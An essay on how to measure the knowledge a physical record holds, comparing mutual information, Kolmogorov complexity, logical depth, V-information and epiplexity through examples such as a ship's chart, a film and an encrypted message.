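1. Make a pair of keys from the first possible starting number.
2. Compare the public key with the one on the envelope.
3. If they differ, go on to the next starting number.
4. If they agree, open the message with the private key and print it.

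This is a short program, since it needs only the encryption software and a loop, but it is hopeless in practice. There are about $10^{77}$ starting numbers, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would take more than $10^{50}$ years on average. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't limit running time, so the sealed message scores almost as high as the chart and higher than the film, which any sailor could watch. duck_master's criterion has the same problem if "simple" means a short program. duck_master thought that nobody could act on the records of a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes, but a short program can try every possible observation until the hash matches.

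If the crew had used a one-time pad and destroyed the key, the score would be about zero, as the mutual information was, because the decoder would have to contain either the key's million digits or the coast itself. Program length therefore distinguishes a message whose key is as long as the message from one whose key is short, but it can't distinguish a short key we have from one we would have to guess.

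### Thompson's reasons for withdrawing the proposal

Thompson withdrew her suggestion in a second comment. Her first reason was that she had confused the length of a program with the time or memory it needs. The go-kart's sensor readings are awkward to use mainly because turning them into a map takes a lot of computation, and even a short program can require a lot of it.

Her second reason was that the expected value of her measure is close to ordinary mutual information. The theorem she had in mind is in Grünwald and Vitányi. Let $P$ be the joint probability distribution of coasts and records, and $K(P)$ the length of the shortest program that computes it. Write $I(x:r)$ for the algorithmic mutual information of a particular coast and record, which is Thompson's difference apart from a small correction that makes it symmetrical. Then, up to a constant,

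$$I(X;R) - K(P) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[I(x:r)\right] \;\le\; I(X;R) + 2K(P).$$

So the complexity of the relation between coasts and records limits how much the two measures can differ on average. The difference is small for the chart because the relation is simple, but for the film the relation includes how lenses, light and weather turn a shore into pictures. The film could therefore score 100,000 bits less than its million bits of mutual information about the survey.

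I think the theorem is slightly less damaging than Thompson thought, because that gap of 100,000 bits is a real improvement. Making a chart from the film could never count as a gain in mutual information, but it raises the score on Thompson's measure from 900,000 to 999,900, because someone with the new chart no longer needs to tell rock from sand in a photograph. The gain can't exceed about the length of the program that made the chart, though, since anyone with the film could run that program first. The program is the same length for a coast of a billion points, where a gain of 100,000 bits would be negligible.

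If Flint's vacuum cleaner uses a 5,000-bit learning algorithm to turn years of video into a model of human psychology, that step adds at most about 5,000 bits by Thompson's measure, even though it is the step that would worry Flint most.

### Random digits and the laws of physics

Chris_Leong had first suggested a simpler measure, the complexity of the string an artefact lets us reproduce. Flint answered that a random string and a string describing the fundamental laws of physics would both have high Kolmogorov complexity. He wanted to know which features of the second string give an agent power over its surroundings.

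If we compress a statement of the laws as far as possible, no redundancy is left, and the result looks just like random digits. The difference must therefore lie in how the string relates to other things. Thompson's formula takes this into account. Let $x$ be a million bits of observations of planets, tides and falling stones. The laws shorten the description of $x$, while a random string doesn't.

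The formula still undervalues them, because a record can't save more bits than its own complexity:

$$K(x) - K(x\mid r) \le K(r) + \text{constant}.$$

If the laws take 10,000 bits to state, their score is at most about 10,000, however much they explain, because the shortest program for the observations already contains them. Having the laws on paper therefore saves a reader only the bits needed to state them. The list of rock and sand scores a hundred times as much for a million unrelated facts about one shore. These scores are right for a reader with unlimited computing power, who could find the laws by trying all short programs on the observations, but people took thousands of years to find them.

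The laws do better if we consider the observations separately. They may save 10,000 bits in describing the planets, 10,000 for the tides and 10,000 for falling stones, although they save only 10,000 for all three together. Neither random digits nor the list of rock and sand has this breadth. Chris_Leong suggested a similar measure, in which a record earns points for each important string it helps to reproduce, and we might divide the total by the complexity of the decoder. Chris_Leong also saw two problems with it. The strings may contain overlapping information, and somebody has to decide how important each one is.

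### Notches for the moon

Flint gave a second example against duck_master's claim that a simple representation makes knowledge actionable. Suppose someone records the path of the moon over many nights by carving notches in a piece of wood. The notches are a very simple representation, but they don't contain actionable knowledge the way a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does, even if the textbook is a PDF.

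The example shows that a short decoder isn't sufficient for the kind of knowledge Flint has in mind, since we need little more than a ruler to get the moon's past positions from the notches. It also suggests that a short decoder isn't necessary. A decoder has to be very long to get anything from the textbook, because it must handle the file format, the alphabet, English and mathematics.

A defender could reply that we shouldn't count the length of an English decoder against the textbook, because English readers already exist. Chris_Leong similarly argued that what a piece of storage contains depends in practice on the interpretative frames in its environment. We could write $e$ for those parts of the environment and use $K(x\mid e) - K(x\mid r,e)$, much as Dretske allowed for what the receiver already knows. But if $e$ covers the whole environment, it includes the coast or the moon itself,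 so no record adds anything. We would have to include the readers and leave out what they read about, so we would first have to find the readers.

Flint's comparison somewhat undervalues the notches, since we can't work out where the moon will be tonight from a textbook without observations. Given enough nights, the notches also contain some of the physics. Grünwald and Vitányi explain how, using observations of the heavenly bodies as their example. The shortest description of such data has two parts, one for the laws and starting conditions and one for the measurement errors. Suppose that each notch gives a position to 10 bits, that a program for the moon's motion takes 2,000 bits, and that correcting its predictions for the carver's errors takes another 3 bits a night. After $N$ nights, the plain list takes $10N$ bits and the description that uses the program takes $2{,}000 + 3N$. The description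 with the program becomes shorter after about 286 nights. At 1,000 nights it is half as long as the list, at 5,000 bits instead of 10,000.

A reader with unlimited computing power could therefore recover a theory of the moon's motion from the wood. It might not be Newton's, because a sum of a few cycles could fit the moon's motion in fewer bits. Gravity is worth stating only if we also want to describe tides and cannonballs, which the notches don't record. So the textbook differs from the wood in two ways. It applies to many more things, which we can detect by comparing program lengths if we ask about enough of them. It also spares its reader the work of discovering the theory, which program length doesn't measure.

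### Separating structure from noise

Several measures use Kolmogorov complexity to separate an object's regularities from its accidental details. They seem well suited to Flint's examples, because a random string has only accidental details, while a law has only regularities.

Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, is the length of the regular part of the shortest description. Grünwald and Vitányi define a close relative of it using sets. We describe a string $x$ by first describing a set $S$ that contains it, and then saying which member of the set it is, which takes $\log_2|S|$ bits. Among the sets for which

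$$K(S) + \log_2|S| = K(x) + \text{constant},$$

we choose the one with the smallest $K(S)$. That $K(S)$ measures the structure in $x$. For a random string, $S$ can be the set of all strings of the same length, which takes very few bits to describe. For a row of ones, $S$ can contain just that row, which is also easy to describe. So both have almost no structure. For the thousand notches, $S$ is the set of all carvings that fit the theory to within the carver's accuracy. It takes about 2,000 bits to describe, and the other 3,000 bits count as noise.

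This gives the result Flint wanted for the random string but the wrong result for the chart. We assumed that rock and sand had no pattern, so a perfectly accurate list of them has almost no structure and scores the same as the pebbles. Suppose instead that 70% of the points are rock, with no other pattern. The structural part is then little more than the number of rocky points, which takes about 20 bits, and the remaining 881,000 bits count as noise. A captain who needs a sandy place to land wants some of those bits. The measure also doesn't compare the string with the world, so an elaborate textbook of false physics could have as much structure as a true one.

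Effective complexity, due to Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, is the length of a concise description of an object's regularities. They represent the regularities by an ensemble, a probability distribution $E$ over objects that share them. They choose $E$ to make $K(E) + H(E)$ as small as possible, or nearly so, and the effective complexity is $K(E)$. This is close to sophistication, except that we may also specify in advance which features the ensemble has to preserve. If we specify the position of every rock, the chart's million bits count again, but only because we decided that rocks matter. A geologist or a painter might have chosen other features. duck_master's guess, that knowledge is actionable when it is succinct in terms of natural abstractions, would require some features to stand out without anyone choosing them.

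### Counting the running time

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures the work that an object represents. The depth of $x$ is the running time of the fastest program that prints $x$ and is close to the shortest possible:

$$D_s(x) = \min_p\{\,\text{time}(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\,\}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of extra bits we allow. Random strings are shallow because the quickest way to produce them is to copy them out. A row of ones is also shallow. Bennett's example of a deep object is an almanac that gives the positions of the moon and planets for every day of the next century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from doing the calculations.

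This explains one way a record can be valuable without adding information in the usual sense. But depth measures the computation needed to produce a string, whether or not the string is useful. Applying a scrambling rule to a row of zeros a trillion trillion times would presumably produce a very deep string of no use to anyone. The most compressed statement of the laws of physics, by contrast, is shallow, because no program for it is shorter than one that copies it out, and copying takes little computation.

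We can also apply depth to the decoder by asking how long a decoder of nearly the shortest length takes to get from a record to the coast. For the chart, it takes a moment. For the sealed message, the time depends on $s$, the number of extra bits we allow. The search program is about 10,000 bits long and would run for more than $10^{50}$ years. Another program has the right 256-digit starting number written into it and opens the message at once. Nobody could write this program, because the crew have destroyed the key, but it exists as a mathematical object. If we allow 100 extra bits, the second program is too long to count and the message is far harder to read than the chart, but if we allow 300, it counts and the message is about as easy to read.

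Leonid Levin's measure, $Kt$, avoids the need to choose $s$ by adding length and time together:

$$Kt(x\mid r) = \min_p\{\,|p| + \log_2 \text{time}(p) : U(p,r) = x\,\}.$$

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, $Kt$ is computable, though only by a very slow search. Levin used the logarithm of the running time because he was interested in how long it takes to find a program as well as to run it. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, so it lengthens the search as much as doubling the running time does.

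The logarithm also makes the $Kt$ score far too low for the sealed message. If each attempt at the key takes a billion steps, the whole search takes about $2^{286}$ steps, which adds only 286 to the program's 10,000 bits. The score hardly changes, at 10,286 out of a million. The program with the starting number written into it is 256 bits longer and takes about a billion steps, which adds 30, so its total is the same. $Kt$ therefore doesn't distinguish between having the 256 digits and having to guess them, although the crew can read the message only if they have the digits.

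A strict limit on running time would exclude the search but not the program that contains the starting number. To exclude that program too, we have to require a single decoder to work on many voyages with different keys, so that nobody can write the answer for one voyage into it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which measures the structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn, describes the corresponding case for pseudorandom numbers. A short program can produce the output of a strong generator, but an observer without the key cannot tell that output from coin tosses in a realistic amount of time.

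## Knowledge as information a limited agent can extract

The chart and the sealed message hold the same cove number, but a reader can get it from the chart in a moment, while extracting it from the message would take longer than anyone has. This may be the general difference between knowledge and mere information. On this account, a record holds knowledge to the extent that somebody has already done the computing its reader would otherwise have to do.

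Flint illustrates the idea with four sources of knowledge about chemistry:

1. a textbook,
2. the research papers behind it, which contain enough for a patient reader to reconstruct it,
3. the measurements on which those papers rest, and
4. the laboratory equipment and materials, with which anyone could make the measurements again.

Each source on the list contains every answer that the one above it does, and usually more. We can even find out from the materials how much a particular flask weighs, which no textbook records. But answers take more effort to extract from each source than from the one above it. Mutual information doesn't account for this effort, so it ranks the materials first and the textbook last.

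Flint was replying to a reader who had proposed limiting the effort. The reader defined a region's knowledge of a subject as the number of yes-or-no questions about the subject that an observer new to it could confidently answer with access to the region, using no more than a fixed effort $E$. Finding the harbour requires answering three such questions. An observer could answer them in seconds with the chart and in hours with the film. The sealed message would take more than $10^{50}$ years, and the stone would require a laboratory that can count broken bonds.

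The ranking depends on $E$. Someone with one evening will learn more chemistry from the textbook, but someone with a century and a good laboratory might learn more from the materials. I don't think this is a defect, because the textbook is less useful to someone with that much time. The proposal does have gaps. We can ask whether an apple weighs less than 10 kilograms, less than 10.1, and so on without end, so somebody has to group the questions before counting them. Confident answers must also be correct, since a reader of the chart numbered from the wrong end will answer all three questions confidently and wrongly. A separate problem is that some questions matter more than others. Flint also asked how to define effort. Another reader's description of knowledge as "crystallized computation" suggests counting the steps of computing that remain.

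### Logical omniscience

Philosophers had already met this difficulty in the logic of knowledge. In the standard model, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka in the 1960s, an agent knows a proposition if it is true in every situation that the agent's information leaves open. But mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so on this model everybody knows all of them, as well as every consequence of anything else they know. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. The observer in Shannon's theory is omniscient in the same way, which is why destroying the private key made no difference to the mutual information.

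Robert Stalnaker, who defends the idea of belief as a set of open possibilities, considered whether to count only information that the agent can access, but he saw a difficulty. Most people need a while to answer "What are the prime factors of 1591?" but can quickly answer "Are 37 and 43 the prime factors of 1591?" The same information answers both questions, so we can't say whether it is accessible until we say which question it is meant to answer.

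Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo accept this result and base their account on it. Most people get stuck when asked for an English word that ends in "mt", although they would agree at once that "dreamt" is such a word. Elga and Rayo conclude that to describe a person's state of mind, we have to say which information is available to them for which purposes, not just list the information they have.

The same is true of records. Suppose the film aboard our ship runs for eight hours, with one hour for each cove. We need to watch one hour to find out whether the harbour is in cove 5, but we may need to watch seven to find out which cove it is in.

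Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a formal version in the 1990s, called algorithmic knowledge. An agent consists of some data and an algorithm that can answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" when asked about a proposition. The agent knows the proposition if its algorithm answers "yes" when run on its data. Such an agent can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing the factors of 1591, because its algorithm may stop before it finds them. The definition doesn't require the algorithm's answers to be correct, so we have to add that condition.

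### Aaronson's reply to the waterfall argument

In his 2011 essay on complexity, Aaronson asks what it takes to know a number. The largest known prime at the time was $2^{43{,}112{,}609}-1$, which has almost 13 million digits. Someone could try to break the record by announcing "the first prime larger than that". This phrase describes exactly one number, which is certainly prime, and we could write a program that would eventually print it. Yet nobody would call it a known prime. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast method for getting the digits from the first description, in time roughly proportional to how many there are, but no comparably fast method that is guaranteed to work for the second.

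Aaronson's reply to the waterfall argument uses the same idea. He grants that some translation turns the states of a waterfall into good chess moves. But he conjectures that for any chess program with access to the waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without it, using about the same time and memory. If so, the translation has to work out the moves itself, and the waterfall contributes nothing.

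This also deals with the decoder with the rule "if the stone is in this state, answer 5", since a program that prints "5" without using the stone does just as well. It also gives the right result for Bennett's almanac, because a navigator with the almanac can find the moon's position much faster than one with only the equations of motion.

The test is less helpful for comparing the chart with the film. No amount of computing would locate the harbour without some record of it, so both records help. Complexity theory usually deals with how running time grows as problems get larger, but our coast has only eight coves. For a case like this, we need a measure of how much each record helps us locate the harbour within a particular computing budget.

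### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide such a measure. They describe the limited agent by a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that it may use, such as all those that run within some time limit. A predictor $f$ takes a record $r$ and gives a probability to each possible state of the world. It can also make a prediction with no record, which we write as $f[\varnothing]$. Let $X$ be the state of the world and $R$ the record. The measure compares the best predictions with and without the record:

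$$H_{\mathcal V}(X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](X)\right],$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[R](X)\right],$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to X) = H_{\mathcal V}(X) - H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid R).$$

Each expectation averages a penalty in bits, which is zero if the predictor was certain of the right answer and large if it was nearly certain of a wrong one. "Inf" means the lowest average penalty that predictors in the family can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The difference, called V-information, measures in bits how much the record improves the agent's predictions. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, V-information equals the mutual information.

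Xu and colleagues impose one condition on the family, called optional ignorance. If the agent can make a prediction from some record, it must also be able to make that prediction without looking at any record. The agent can therefore ignore a misleading record, so V-information is never negative.

We can now put numbers on the film. Let $\mathcal V_h$ contain every way of guessing the cove after watching at most $h$ hours of it. With probability $h/8$ the viewer sees the harbour, and otherwise $8-h$ coves remain equally likely. The V-information is therefore

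$$3 - \frac{8-h}{8}\log_2(8-h).$$

The table compares the film with the chart and the sealed message. It assumes that the crew use a new pair of keys on every voyage and that no feasible program breaks the encryption.

| Hours available | Chart | Film | Sealed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 0.54 bits | About 0 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 1.06 bits | About 0 |
| 4 | 3 bits | 2 bits | About 0 |
| 7 | 3 bits | 3 bits | About 0 |

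For these three records, this is the result Flint wanted and the correspondence account couldn't produce. It also measures what the crew member adds by watching the film and writing down the cove. For a reader with one hour, the new chart provides 2.46 bits more than the film did.

### When adding two digits creates a bit

A smaller example shows exactly how computing raises V-information. Suppose a crew member writes down which half of the coast has the harbour, using 0 for west and 1 for east, and hides this digit with a one-time pad. This time the crew keep the pad, so the cabin contains two slips of paper, one with the random digit $A$ and the other with the disguised digit $B$. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other is. The original digit is their exclusive-or, $C = A\oplus B$, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

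The two slips together determine $C$, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. Now suppose that the agent can use only linear logistic predictors, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a probability:

$$P(C=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_0 + w_1A + w_2B.$$

Write $z_{ab}$ for the total when $A=a$ and $B=b$, and let $\ell(u) = \log_2(1+e^u)$. The penalty is $\ell(z)$ when $C$ is 0 and $\ell(-z)$ when $C$ is 1. The four combinations of digits are equally likely, so the average penalty is

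$$\tfrac14\left[\ell(z_{00}) + \ell(z_{11}) + \ell(-z_{01}) + \ell(-z_{10})\right].$$

Because $z$ is a weighted sum, $z_{00}+z_{11}$ and $z_{01}+z_{10}$ both equal $2w_0+w_1+w_2$, so the four arguments of $\ell$ add up to zero. The graph of $\ell$ curves upwards, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average argument, which is $\ell(0) = 1$. Therefore, no choice of weights gets the penalty below 1 bit. An agent with no slips can already achieve 1 bit by giving each half a probability of 50%, so the V-information is zero.

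If someone computes the exclusive-or and writes it on a third slip, the agent can use $z = w_0 + w_1C$. With $w_0=-10$ and $w_1=20$, the penalty is about 0.00007 bits, and larger weights bring it as close to zero as we like. So the third slip has 1 bit of V-information, although the other two already determine its value.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with encryption. If the public key is known, a text and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with anything we might want to predict. But the encrypted text has almost no V-information for ordinary language-processing programs, and decrypting it raises the amount.

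The V-information from $X$ to $Y$ can also differ from that from $Y$ to $X$, whereas $I(X;Y)$ always equals $I(Y;X)$. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product. For an agent with realistic limits, the primes therefore provide much V-information about the product, but the product provides very little about the primes. Cryptographers call such functions one-way, and modern cryptography rests on the assumption that they exist.

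Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on a function that they believe to be one-way, eight steps of an elementary cellular automaton called rule 30. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, in which each cell's next state depends only on its own present state and those of its two neighbours. The model learned to predict the later row from the earlier one as well as is theoretically possible, but it remained measurably worse than the theoretical best at predicting the earlier row from the later one.

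### Whether this breaks the data-processing inequality

Computing on a record can never raise its mutual information with the world, but it can raise its V-information. Xu and colleagues write that V-information behaves "in violation of" the data-processing inequality. But Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say there is no violation, because the computation only makes existing information more usable. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, again call it a violation, although Kawin Ethayarajh also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

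I think Zhang and colleagues are right. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and the three slips obey it, because the first two together have 1 bit of mutual information with $C$ and so does the third. V-information is a different quantity, and one step of the proof fails for it. Someone who has the whole film and unlimited computing power learns nothing from a chart made from it, but someone with only an hour to spare learns something.

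The theorem even limits what computing can achieve for a limited agent. Suppose that $\mathcal V$ contains every fixed guess, meaning every set of probabilities that the agent could state without looking at anything. Then $H_{\mathcal V}(X)$ equals the ordinary entropy, and the agent's predictions from a record can't be better than those of an unlimited observer. If $t(R)$ is anything we compute from the record, it follows that

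$$I_{\mathcal V}(t(R)\to X) \;\le\; I(t(R);X) \;\le\; I(R;X).$$

So mutual information is the upper limit on what processing can extract. Processing the film can't give the crew more than 3 bits about the cove, and processing a number drawn from a hat can't give them any. This also answers the objection about Flint's robot vacuum cleaner, which added no mutual information when it went from videos of people to a model of their psychology. That step can greatly increase V-information, but not beyond the mutual information in the videos.

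### A key that nobody has found

The sealed message had almost no V-information in the table only because each voyage was assumed to have new keys. Suppose instead that the crew used one pair of keys for all voyages and then destroyed the private key. Let $\mathcal V$ contain every program that runs within an hour. One of these programs has the private key written into it, so it can open every message and find the harbour. Since V-information depends on the best predictor in the family, the sealed message now has the full 3 bits.

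The crew are no better off, because they can't find this program without searching through about $10^{77}$ starting numbers. The definition limits how long a predictor can take to run but not how long it takes to find, as Finzi and colleagues also point out.

For the same reason, V-information can't represent the discovery of a single mathematical fact, such as the product that duck_master found with a calculator. If the family includes every fixed guess, one of them gives the right answer probability 1, so the V-information of the calculator's display is zero. The result is sensible only if we ask about products of numbers chosen at random, so that no single guess is always right.

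Algorithmic knowledge does better here because it depends on the algorithm the agent actually has. A crew without the key have no algorithm that answers "yes" to "Is the harbour in cove 5?", and duck_master had none that gave the product quickly. But to apply algorithmic knowledge to Flint's shipping container, we would first have to find the agent and its algorithm, whereas V-information only requires us to choose a family.

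In practice, researchers estimate V-information by training one model with the record and another without it, then comparing their predictions on new examples. Training wouldn't find the private key, so the estimate for the sealed messages would be close to zero. That would be far too low for V-information as defined, but about right for what the crew can use. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training large models doesn't guarantee finding the best predictor.

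Their own study shows that the result depends on the reader. They used product listings on the online marketplace Etsy from before and after the release of ChatGPT. One language model decided whether to select each product, and they fine-tuned another to predict the decision with and without the text of the listing. The text provided 0.143 bits more information about the decision after the release than before it, over 40% of the largest increase possible. A study with human readers found little or no change in how much information the listings gave people. The experiment measures how well the text predicts a model's decisions, but not whether any of the text is true.

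### Epiplexity

V-information needs somebody to say what the record is supposed to predict. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much a limited observer could learn from data without naming a task in advance. They start from a two-part description like the one Grünwald and Vitányi use for the heavenly bodies, in which a program states the regularities and the remaining bits correct its predictions. The difference is a time limit. Let $\mathcal P_T$ contain the programs that can both generate examples of the data and calculate the probability of any given example within $T$ steps. The best program for random data $X$ is

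$$P^\star = \underset{P\in\mathcal P_T}{\arg\min}\left\{|P| + \mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\},$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity of the data is the length of this program, $S_T(X) = |P^\star|$. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X) = \mathbb E[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)]$, which measures how random the data still look to this observer.

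A long sequence of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts the tosses better than a short one that gives every outcome the same probability. A string that repeats "01" has very little of either.

The definition works well for pseudorandom numbers. A generator might stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The output has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy, and its Kolmogorov complexity is also low. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with a realistic time limit, the output has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and its epiplexity is close to a small constant.

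The proof supposes that a fast program could predict the generator's $n$-bit outputs better than chance, and uses that program as a test. A string passes if the program gives it a probability of at least $2^{-(n-t)}$. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most $2^{n-t}$ strings pass, and a string of true coin tosses passes with probability at most $2^{-t}$. If the generator's outputs passed noticeably more often, we would have a fast way to tell them from coin tosses, which the definition of the generator rules out. The program can't store the seed, because it has to work for every seed.

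It is harder to prove that any data have high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. Doubling the length therefore adds only a constant number of bits to the guaranteed minimum. They call this a very modest amount, and their proof doesn't produce a specific example.

How the proof works matters more for our question than the size of the bound. The proof uses a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a certain key, and it shows that for some keys the best program cannot be very short. It compares short programs with a long one that has the key written into it. The definition allows this long program even though no fast learner could discover the key from the data.

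This affects our sealed messages too. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of epiplexity for predicting one thing from another. Suppose again that all the voyages have the same keys, and that the decryption software takes 10,000 bits. A program that includes the software and the 256-bit starting number saves 3 bits per voyage, so it becomes the best description after about 3,400 voyages. From then on, the conditional epiplexity of the coves given the messages is about 10,256 bits, although nobody could learn any of this structure by studying them.

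Epiplexity therefore counts the information needed to write a key down but not the work of finding it. Like Thompson's measure, it also leaves out the work of discovering the laws of physics, because the best program for enough observations can include those laws if applying them fits within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could restrict the programs to models that a given training procedure can reach. This restriction seems essential for the question of knowledge, because a textbook's main advantage over raw data is that its reader doesn't have to make the discoveries.

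### Structure on a learning curve

Nobody can search through all the programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method records the model's loss, which is the number of bits by which each new piece of data surprises it. They add up how far each loss is above what the finished model's loss on the same piece would be:

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right).$$

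Here $Z_i$ is the piece of data at step $i$, $P_i$ is the model just before it trains on that piece, and $P_M$ is the finished model. On a graph of the loss, the sum is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits to 4 over a million pieces of data, the area is half of 6 times a million, or 3 million bits. If it falls steadily to 4 bits over the first thousand pieces and then stays there, the area is 3,000 bits. If the loss never falls, the area is zero.

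This estimate isn't a strict bound on the length of any program. A second method produces an actual code for the trained model by recording how a student model learns from examples generated by a teacher model. It usually takes two to ten times as long to run as the first method. The first method tends to give figures several times larger, but both mostly rank data in the same order by how much structure they have.

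In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran three 64-cell cellular automata for 48 steps from random starting rows, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens, the units in which a language model reads data.

| Automaton | How the loss changed | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
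| Rule 30 | Didn't fall | High | Almost none |
| Rule 54 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short, and the computer did the same amount of work for each. For rule 54, the model gradually learned partial regularities, probably including small patterns that travel along the row and collide. An observer with enough computing power would not need these regularities, because it could run the rule step by step.

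In a further test, models of rule 54 at first extracted more structure as their computing budget increased. Beyond a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps became the better choice, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues that a model can learn a good deal from simulated market crises, but that the epiplexity of the simulated data may collapse if the model also has the simulator's code. Higher epiplexity therefore doesn't always mean that an observer is better informed, since it can also mean that the observer lacks a shortcut.

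Finzi and colleagues also compared natural data, using models with up to 160 million parameters and a limit of $6\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by records of chess games. A set of small images had the most information in total but the least epiplexity. More than 99% of its information was random to the models, much of it in the exact values of individual pixels.

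### Learnable structure and useful structure

If epiplexity measures reusable structure, models trained on data with more of it should do better at tasks they weren't trained for. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested this by training a separate small language model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, medical papers and computer code. The estimated epiplexity of the text had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's average score on seven tasks. That correlation is high, but it is based on only five points ($p = 0.05$), and the study shares two authors with the original paper.

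They then chose training data to increase epiplexity as fast as possible. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this data averaged 43.3% over ten tasks, compared with 42.8% using the best existing selection method and 42.2% using no selection. With a smaller model, the advantage over the existing method was only 0.1 percentage points. These gains are small but in the direction the theory predicts.

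Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built a case where the amount of structure is a misleading guide to how well models perform on changed data. Each sequence in two artificial datasets had a long background pattern followed by a short clue. Dataset A had an elaborate, repetitive background and a reliable clue in only about 10% of its sequences. Dataset B had a simpler background and a reliable clue in about 95%. Li trained models on both, changed the background, and tested how accurately a small classifier could predict the clue's answer from the models' internal states. A proxy for total structure was higher for A than for B in all three runs. The classifier was more accurate with the models trained on B in two of the runs, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and there was almost no difference in the third.

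This is weak evidence against epiplexity itself. Li's stand-in for it is essentially the lowest loss the model reached, and data too simple to have much epiplexity can also produce a low loss. But Finzi and colleagues accept the general point that a model may learn a lot of structure that has nothing to do with a given task.

A more basic limitation for our purposes is that epiplexity measures what could be learned from data, not what an agent has learned. The film aboard our ship has high epiplexity because a learner could find out from its eight hours of pictures how waves break and clouds move. The chart has almost none, because it shows one of eight equally likely coves, and a thousand such charts from different coasts would look like rolls of an eight-sided die. Epiplexity therefore ranks the film far above the chart, whereas V-information with a short time limit does the reverse. *A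 Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures how much structure is available, whether or not anyone learns it.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the same word for the structure an agent has encoded in its internal state, which is closer to what Flint was looking for. But it defines the amount of this structure as the mutual information between the agent's state and the hidden structure of its environment. This brings back the problem with the correspondence account, because an agent that stored everything it saw in encrypted form and lost the key would still get the highest score.

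## Whether a record nobody uses is knowledge

Suppose our ship sinks in a storm on the way home, with everyone aboard. A crew member had drawn an accurate chart, but nobody had yet steered by it. Flint uses a case like this against the action account, which measures knowledge by its effect on what somebody does. On that account, no knowledge accumulated during the voyage, because the chart never changed what anyone did. Flint finds it strange to deny that the chart was knowledge just because it was later lost, when anyone who boarded the ship before it sank could have watched an accurate chart take shape.

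A defender of the action account could reply that the crew might have survived and used the chart. Flint therefore imagines a crew unknowingly sailing into a storm that is certain to destroy their ship. He would still say that the ship was accumulating knowledge, which was lost when it sank. The certainty makes less difference than it seems to, because the starting position of a Game of Life board fixes everything that follows, so any record that goes unused was always certain to go unused. If we say that somebody could have used it, we must mean that somebody would have used it on a slightly different board.

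Pattern, who commented on the opening post, saw no great problem. The ship was acquiring information, and if you acquire information and then die, knowledge will probably be lost. Pattern used both words, but someone stricter could reply that the sea destroyed only information, which would have become knowledge once somebody steered by it. That position is consistent, but Flint resists it because he needs a term for what his robot vacuum cleaner might have learned about people before it acts. Someone who reserves "knowledge" for information in use would need another word for what distinguishes a vacuum cleaner with a model of human psychology from one with a drive full of videos.

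### The same argument for the recorder

Under Flint's transplant test, neither the sunken chart nor the go-kart's hard drive, whose recordings are never used, counts as knowledge. Flint thinks the test is wrong about the chart and right about the drive. One commenter on his post about action objected that his argument for the chart works equally well for the drive. We could retrieve the drive and see that its recordings are accurate, and it would be just as odd to deny that they are knowledge because nobody used them later. So it seems we should count both as knowledge or neither.

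The commenter thought that Flint had used "containing knowledge" in two senses. In one sense, a region contains knowledge whether or not any agent can get at it, and in the other, it matters how easily a particular agent can. The commenter also pointed out that the chart and the drive differ in how much computing somebody who has the record must still do before making better decisions about where to turn. Little work remains with a map, and much more with raw sensor data. This difference doesn't depend on whether anybody ever used either record.

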